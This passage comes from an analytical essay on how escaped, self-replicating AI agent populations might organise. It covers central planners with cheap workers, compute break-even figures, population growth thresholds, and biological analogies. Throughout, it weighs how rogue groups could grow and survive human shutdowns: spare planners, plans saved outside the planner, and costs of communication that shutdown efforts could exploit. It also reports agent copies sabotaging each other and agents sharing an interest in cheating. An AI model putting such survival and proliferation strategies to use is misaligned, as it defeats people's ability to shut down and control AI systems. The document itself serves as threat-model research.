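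Planners could avoid this pressure if they agreed not to compete, or if one of them controlled every machine within reach and kept newcomers out. Both would be difficult while people kept releasing new models that might escape. Selection would also be unreliable with only a handful of lineages. If there were five and each relied on a single hosting company, one company could eliminate the fastest-growing lineage by closing its accounts, for reasons unrelated to how much that lineage planned.

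## One planner directing many cheap workers

A lineage can avoid choosing between planning and copying if one or a few agents plan for the rest. In this *central planner and workers* arrangement, the many agents that carry out the plans each use little compute. The group might then have foresight and still copy itself almost as fast as simple replicators do.

Developers already build groups like this. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), the software company Cursor organised hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges. Cursor reports that the agents wrote more than a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

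### When one planner uses less compute

Suppose each worker has 1 unit of compute a day and spends 0.2 units of it on planning. A central planner that uses 100 units a day could plan for all of them. This saves compute if 0.2 × N is greater than 100, where N is the number of workers, so the group needs more than 500 workers. The last column shows how much more the workers would have to get out of their remaining compute for planning to break even:

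| Workers | Planner's compute per worker | Extra output needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | Impossible |
| 500 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

Communication raises the number of workers needed. If exchanging messages takes 0.05 units per worker per day, the group needs 667 workers to break even, and if it takes 0.2 units, no number is enough. A shared plan also helps only with problems that the workers have in common. If half of each worker's planning concerns its own machine, a shared plan saves only 0.1 units per worker, and the group needs 1,000 workers even without counting communication.

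A central planner can also plan better than a worker, because it can run a larger model and look further ahead. But with three options at each step, 500 times as much compute lets it look only five or six steps further.

If one planner directs 5,000 workers, only one agent in 5,001 is a planner, even if its plans make the whole group grow. Counting planners and simple replicators would therefore be a poor way to tell whether selection had favoured foresight.

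### A population that grows only when it is large

Crawley and Tanaka studied what happens when agents pool their search for ways to add more agents. Their growth equation is

τ × dN/dt = N × (κ × p(N) − m)

Here dN/dt is the rate of change of the population N, and τ (tau) is the time one attempt takes. All the agents work together on each attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ (kappa) new agents per existing agent, and the population loses a share m of its agents during every attempt. The population grows if p(N) is greater than m/κ.

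If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on N, so a population that shrank when small would also shrink when large. Pooling changes this. The model treats an attempt as a search with the same multiplying work and diminishing returns as planning several steps ahead. If twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, the chance of success is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

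where p₀ is the chance of success in a test with N₀ agents. Crawley and Tanaka call β (beta) the *collaboration gain*. It is higher when each step of search prevents more failures and lower when there are more options at each step. Setting p(N) equal to m/κ gives the critical population size:

critical N = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − m/κ))^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed with a probability of 0.10, the population needs 0.20 to grow, and β is 0.035. Doubling the population then prevents only 2.4% of the remaining failures. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. If a success doubles the population (κ = 1) and 20% of agents disappear during each attempt (m = 0.2), the averages are:

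| Agents | Chance of success | Average growth per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | −10% |
| 100 | 0.16 | −4% |
| 463 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | +2% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | +8% |

Ecologists call this pattern a *strong Allee effect*. It is named after Warder Allee, who found with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A developer could therefore test 16 AI agents, see the population shrink, and wrongly conclude that a population of 1,000 would shrink too.

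All the agents succeed or fail together, so results depend heavily on luck, which the averages in the table don't show. At 1,000 agents, the population has about two successes for every seven failures. Each success multiplies it by 1.8 and each failure by 0.8, so nine typical attempts leave it about a third smaller. The average is above zero because of a few lucky runs. For a typical run to grow, the population would need about 7,800 agents, though the gap is smaller if each success adds fewer agents.

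The threshold is also very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in groups of 1, 4 and 16 on a security benchmark. The values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on the effort setting, which would put the threshold in the example anywhere between about 90 and 1,800 agents. The benchmark did not test whether agents could add more agents.

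Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory rather than a precise prediction. It assumes that machines never run short, that the mix of agents stays the same, and that the share of agents lost does not depend on population size. They mention that larger populations may be easier to detect but leave this out of the model. The omission matters a lot, because if the loss rate in the example rose from 20% to 25% as the population grew, the threshold would be about 2,900.

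They also count a controller and its subagents as one unit if the group acts as one system. By that definition, a planner with 500 obedient workers is a population of one, and the example's threshold would be 463 such groups. The workers would count separately if each could help to add further agents on its own.

In the model, large populations have an advantage only if their members explore different possibilities and share what they find, so simple replicators that all repeated the same routine would gain nothing from their numbers. A central planner could divide up the search, but agents could also do this among themselves, and the model does not determine which of them should do the planning.

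### What lead agents add

The arrangement can work very well on tasks that split into independent parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, leading a team of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. However, such teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Using nearly four times the tokens to almost double the score is inefficient for an agent that could use those tokens for more attempts.

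*AOrchestra* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in money. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 49% alone at 7 cents per task, and 80% as a lead agent directing copies of itself at 79 cents. The single agent solved about seven times as many tasks per dollar. The team would solve more per dollar only if each attempt had other expenses of more than about $1.07. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B led the same subagents, the team solved 57%, so the quality of the lead made a large difference.

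The quality of the workers may matter much less. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a lead agent with 8 billion parameters reasoned before delegating to subagents with 1.7, 8 or 32 billion. The teams scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6. Reasoning added 8% to task time when the lead agent did it and 77% when the subagents did. The scores are low, but they support concentrating foresight in the lead agent and keeping the workers small.

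Developers have also made planning much cheaper. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a small model trained to direct other agents, which did so for 0.4 cents a task, compared with 18 to 22 cents for GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model. If a rogue planner could cut its compute by the same proportion, it would break even with 12 workers instead of just over 500. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the small model, which would matter if the planner had to be retrained often.

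A planner can also be used only when needed. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a small model runs the task and calls a stronger one for advice when it gets stuck. The advice is usually a plan of only 400 to 700 tokens. On a test of difficult web searches, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its adviser. Sonnet 4.6 alone scored higher than this pair, but the pair cost 85% less per task. The main weakness is that the small model has to detect when it needs help.

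Central planning can also make results much worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total compute. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could look into different questions at once, but 50.3% worse on crafting objects in Minecraft. A single agent could look up a recipe, arrange the materials and craft the object in three steps, while the coordinator gave three agents separate jobs, two of which were unnecessary.

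Setting up one copy on one machine is more like crafting, because each step depends on the one before, while comparing many machines or hosting companies is more like financial analysis. So a central planner would probably help a rogue group more by choosing where its workers went than by directing each step of an installation.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to improve results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A later version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, reports that this rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of validation configurations on two sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy in 81% of its runs, so if the rule applied to copying, a team would not help it on targets that easy.

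A coordinator does not ensure that anyone looks after the group as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average bill below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In the basic team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's.

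Team members were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, and less likely to fix harmful results they noticed. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document from the manager with one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and was allowed to change any part of it. Having team members review each other's work did not reliably help.

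When the task was instead to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview's team did only 3 points worse than the single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap across models. All the models were Claude, and the scores measure which goal the agents favoured rather than how capable they were. Still, workers in a rogue group might similarly overlook a threat to the group because it lay outside their own tasks.

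Agents can also share the planning without a central planner. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose their own tasks, post their findings and check each other's work, to avoid the limit on how many workers one coordinator can manage. Given six hours to rebuild a large document-conversion program, one agent passed 34% of the tests and 1,024 agents passed 55%. That is a small gain for so many more agents, so the approach is useful mainly when time is short. Every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, so none was a cheap worker.

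### If the planner disappears

Suppose people shut down 5% of all agents each week, regardless of type. A population of 5,000 simple replicators loses 250 copies a week and survives. A group with one planner has a 64% chance of losing it within 20 weeks. Its workers could keep following their last instructions, but no planner would revise them when prices or defences changed.

The group could keep spare planners. Three planners would use 300 units a day, so the group would need more than 1,500 workers to break even. If the group lost planners independently of one another, the chance of losing all three in the same week would be one in 8,000. But planners that run on the same model may fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name.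 Planners this similar might all choose the same unreliable hosting company.

If the planner failed, a replacement could start from the latest plan saved outside it, though the group would still need a model capable of revising that plan. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan this way because it can keep only a limited amount of text in view. In the largest team that Zhan and colleagues tested, several agents had the same role and could take over when another failed.

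### The burden of communication

A planner has to spend compute reading its workers' reports. If each daily report took 0.02 units to read, reading reports from 5,000 workers would use all 100 of the planner's units and leave none for planning. Kim and colleagues found that central coordination used 285% more resources than a single agent.

Crawley and Tanaka calculated how such limits change their threshold. When a coordinator's capacity is limited, useful work levels off as the group grows, and the threshold in their example rises from 463 to about 550 agents. If the collaboration gain is below about 0.026, no population of any size grows. If coordination becomes so congested that extra agents reduce the total work done, only populations of about 760 to 2,600 agents grow.

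Teamwork can also fail for reasons other than message volume. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs. Newer models may do better. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both worked on shared files and completed most of their contributions. Naming one agent chief executive made little difference.

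Messages have another drawback for a rogue group, because people may notice them and use them to link machines that had seemed unrelated. Suppose a worker makes 0.5 new copies per period for each unit of compute it has left after planning. Sharing a planner among 5,000 workers frees 0.18 units per worker, enough for 0.09 more copies per period. If the messages raised the loss rate by more than 0.09, the workers would do better planning separately.

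### Workers that copy themselves

Suppose a planner starts new workers from a stored master copy, and a group of 1,000 grows by 10% a week this way. One worker then changes so that it copies itself instead of doing its job. Its descendants inherit the change and double in number every week. They outnumber the rest of the group in the 12th week, even though the group may need its obedient workers to pay for machines.

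Cancer starts in a similar way and, like the worker's disobedience, requires no foresight. A cell acquires mutations that let it keep dividing when the body's signals would normally stop it. Selection among the body's cells favours that cell's descendants, even though they may eventually kill the body and themselves with it.

Workers can also fail to cooperate without any selection. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports tests of eight language models that were told to help each other and lost nothing by helping. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative, so a planner could not assume that choosing them would give it more obedient workers.

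### What keeps bodies and colonies together

**A single reproductive line.** In most animals, the cells that produce eggs and sperm separate from the rest early in development, so a mutation in a liver cell can spread through the liver but cannot pass to the animal's young. Each new body also starts from one cell, so its cells begin with almost no differences for selection to act on. A tumour normally dies with its host, although dogs and Tasmanian devils have cancers whose cells pass from one animal to another.

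The software counterpart is to start every worker from the same master copy, never from another worker. This keeps workers from inheriting small changes, but it does not stop a worker that has gained the ability to copy itself. Many agents already have that ability, whereas the workers of some ant species have no ovaries. A worker that was just a simple program calling a model hosted elsewhere would be closer to those ants, because it would have no model weights to copy. It would also stop working if it lost access to the model.

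Growth is also slower when only the planner can start new workers. A planner that starts 50 workers a day has 4,200 after 12 weeks. A simple replicator that doubles every week has about 4,100 descendants by then and overtakes the planner within days. To keep up, the planner would also have to copy itself, as an ant colony does when it produces new queens that start other colonies.

**Close relatedness.** The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping a relative if

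r × benefit > cost

where r measures how likely the two are to share the same genes by descent. A body's cells are almost perfectly related. A cell in the skin can therefore "afford" to leave no descendants of its own, because the eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Exact copies of an AI agent are at least as closely related. If a worker gives up making one copy so that the planner can make two identical ones, the lineage gains.

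But relatedness only helps while the copies remain alike, and even cancer cells start out as close relatives of the cells around them. AI agents with the same weights can still come into conflict if their instructions differ. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A planner could provoke such fights by giving its workers conflicting orders, even without selection.

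Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers eat nearly all of these eggs, a behaviour called policing, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. A queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters and are more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's sons. Policing therefore benefits the workers' own genes as well as the queen.

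Agents could inspect each other in the same way, but they would have to recognise a harmful change and spend compute looking for it. There is little evidence that they would do this unprompted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence so far that any agent in the OpenAI incident tried to report or stop the others. Those agents shared an interest in cheating, so workers might behave differently if a disobedient copy threatened their own task. The results of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a group would do better to give one agent the job of inspecting than to rely on every agent to do it.

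The Cape honeybee shows what can happen when these protections fail. Its workers can produce daughters without mating. After beekeepers in South Africa moved some colonies north in 1990, the descendants of a single worker began to invade the hives of another subspecies. They lay eggs instead of working, escape most of the policing, and eventually cause the hive to collapse. The parasites are genetically almost identical to each other, but this does not protect the hive, because they are not closely related to the bees they exploit.

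Ant and honeybee workers organise their colony by responding to chemical signals, to each other and to what they find. The queen lays eggs but does not direct them, so in that respect a colony is closer to the leaderless teams of Zhan and colleagues. Colonies show that a group can concentrate reproduction in one member, but not that it benefits from concentrating foresight there. The human body is a better example of shared planning. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and its plans benefit trillions of other cells that do no planning.

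### The worker, the planner or the group

The unit that selection acts on depends mainly on whether the workers or the planner makes the copies. If workers copy themselves, selection acts on each worker and favours those that benefit from the planner without supporting it. The planner may therefore lose its support even though all the workers grow faster with it. If the planner makes every copy, a worker's success does not depend on how many descendants it leaves. Selection then acts on the planner and its workers together, much as it acts on an animal rather than on its skin cells.

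Many groups would fall between these extremes. Suppose group A has 100 workers, all obedient, and grows by 24% per period. Group B has 50 obedient workers, whose number grows by 10% per period, and 50 disobedient ones, whose number grows by 16%. After ten periods, disobedient workers have risen from 50% to 63% of group B, but obedient workers have risen from 75% to 82% of the two groups combined because group A has grown faster. Obedient workers gain share this way only while disobedient workers stay out of group A, and agents that can install copies almost anywhere would be hard to keep out.

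If selection acts on groups, it can favour planning even when nearly all agents are simple workers. It would favour a planner only for what the planner adds to the group's growth, so a planner that deliberated too much would hold back all its workers. Selection among groups would also be slower than selection among single agents, and as unreliable as selection among any small number of lineages, because a population of 50,000 agents in groups of 5,000 contains only ten groups.
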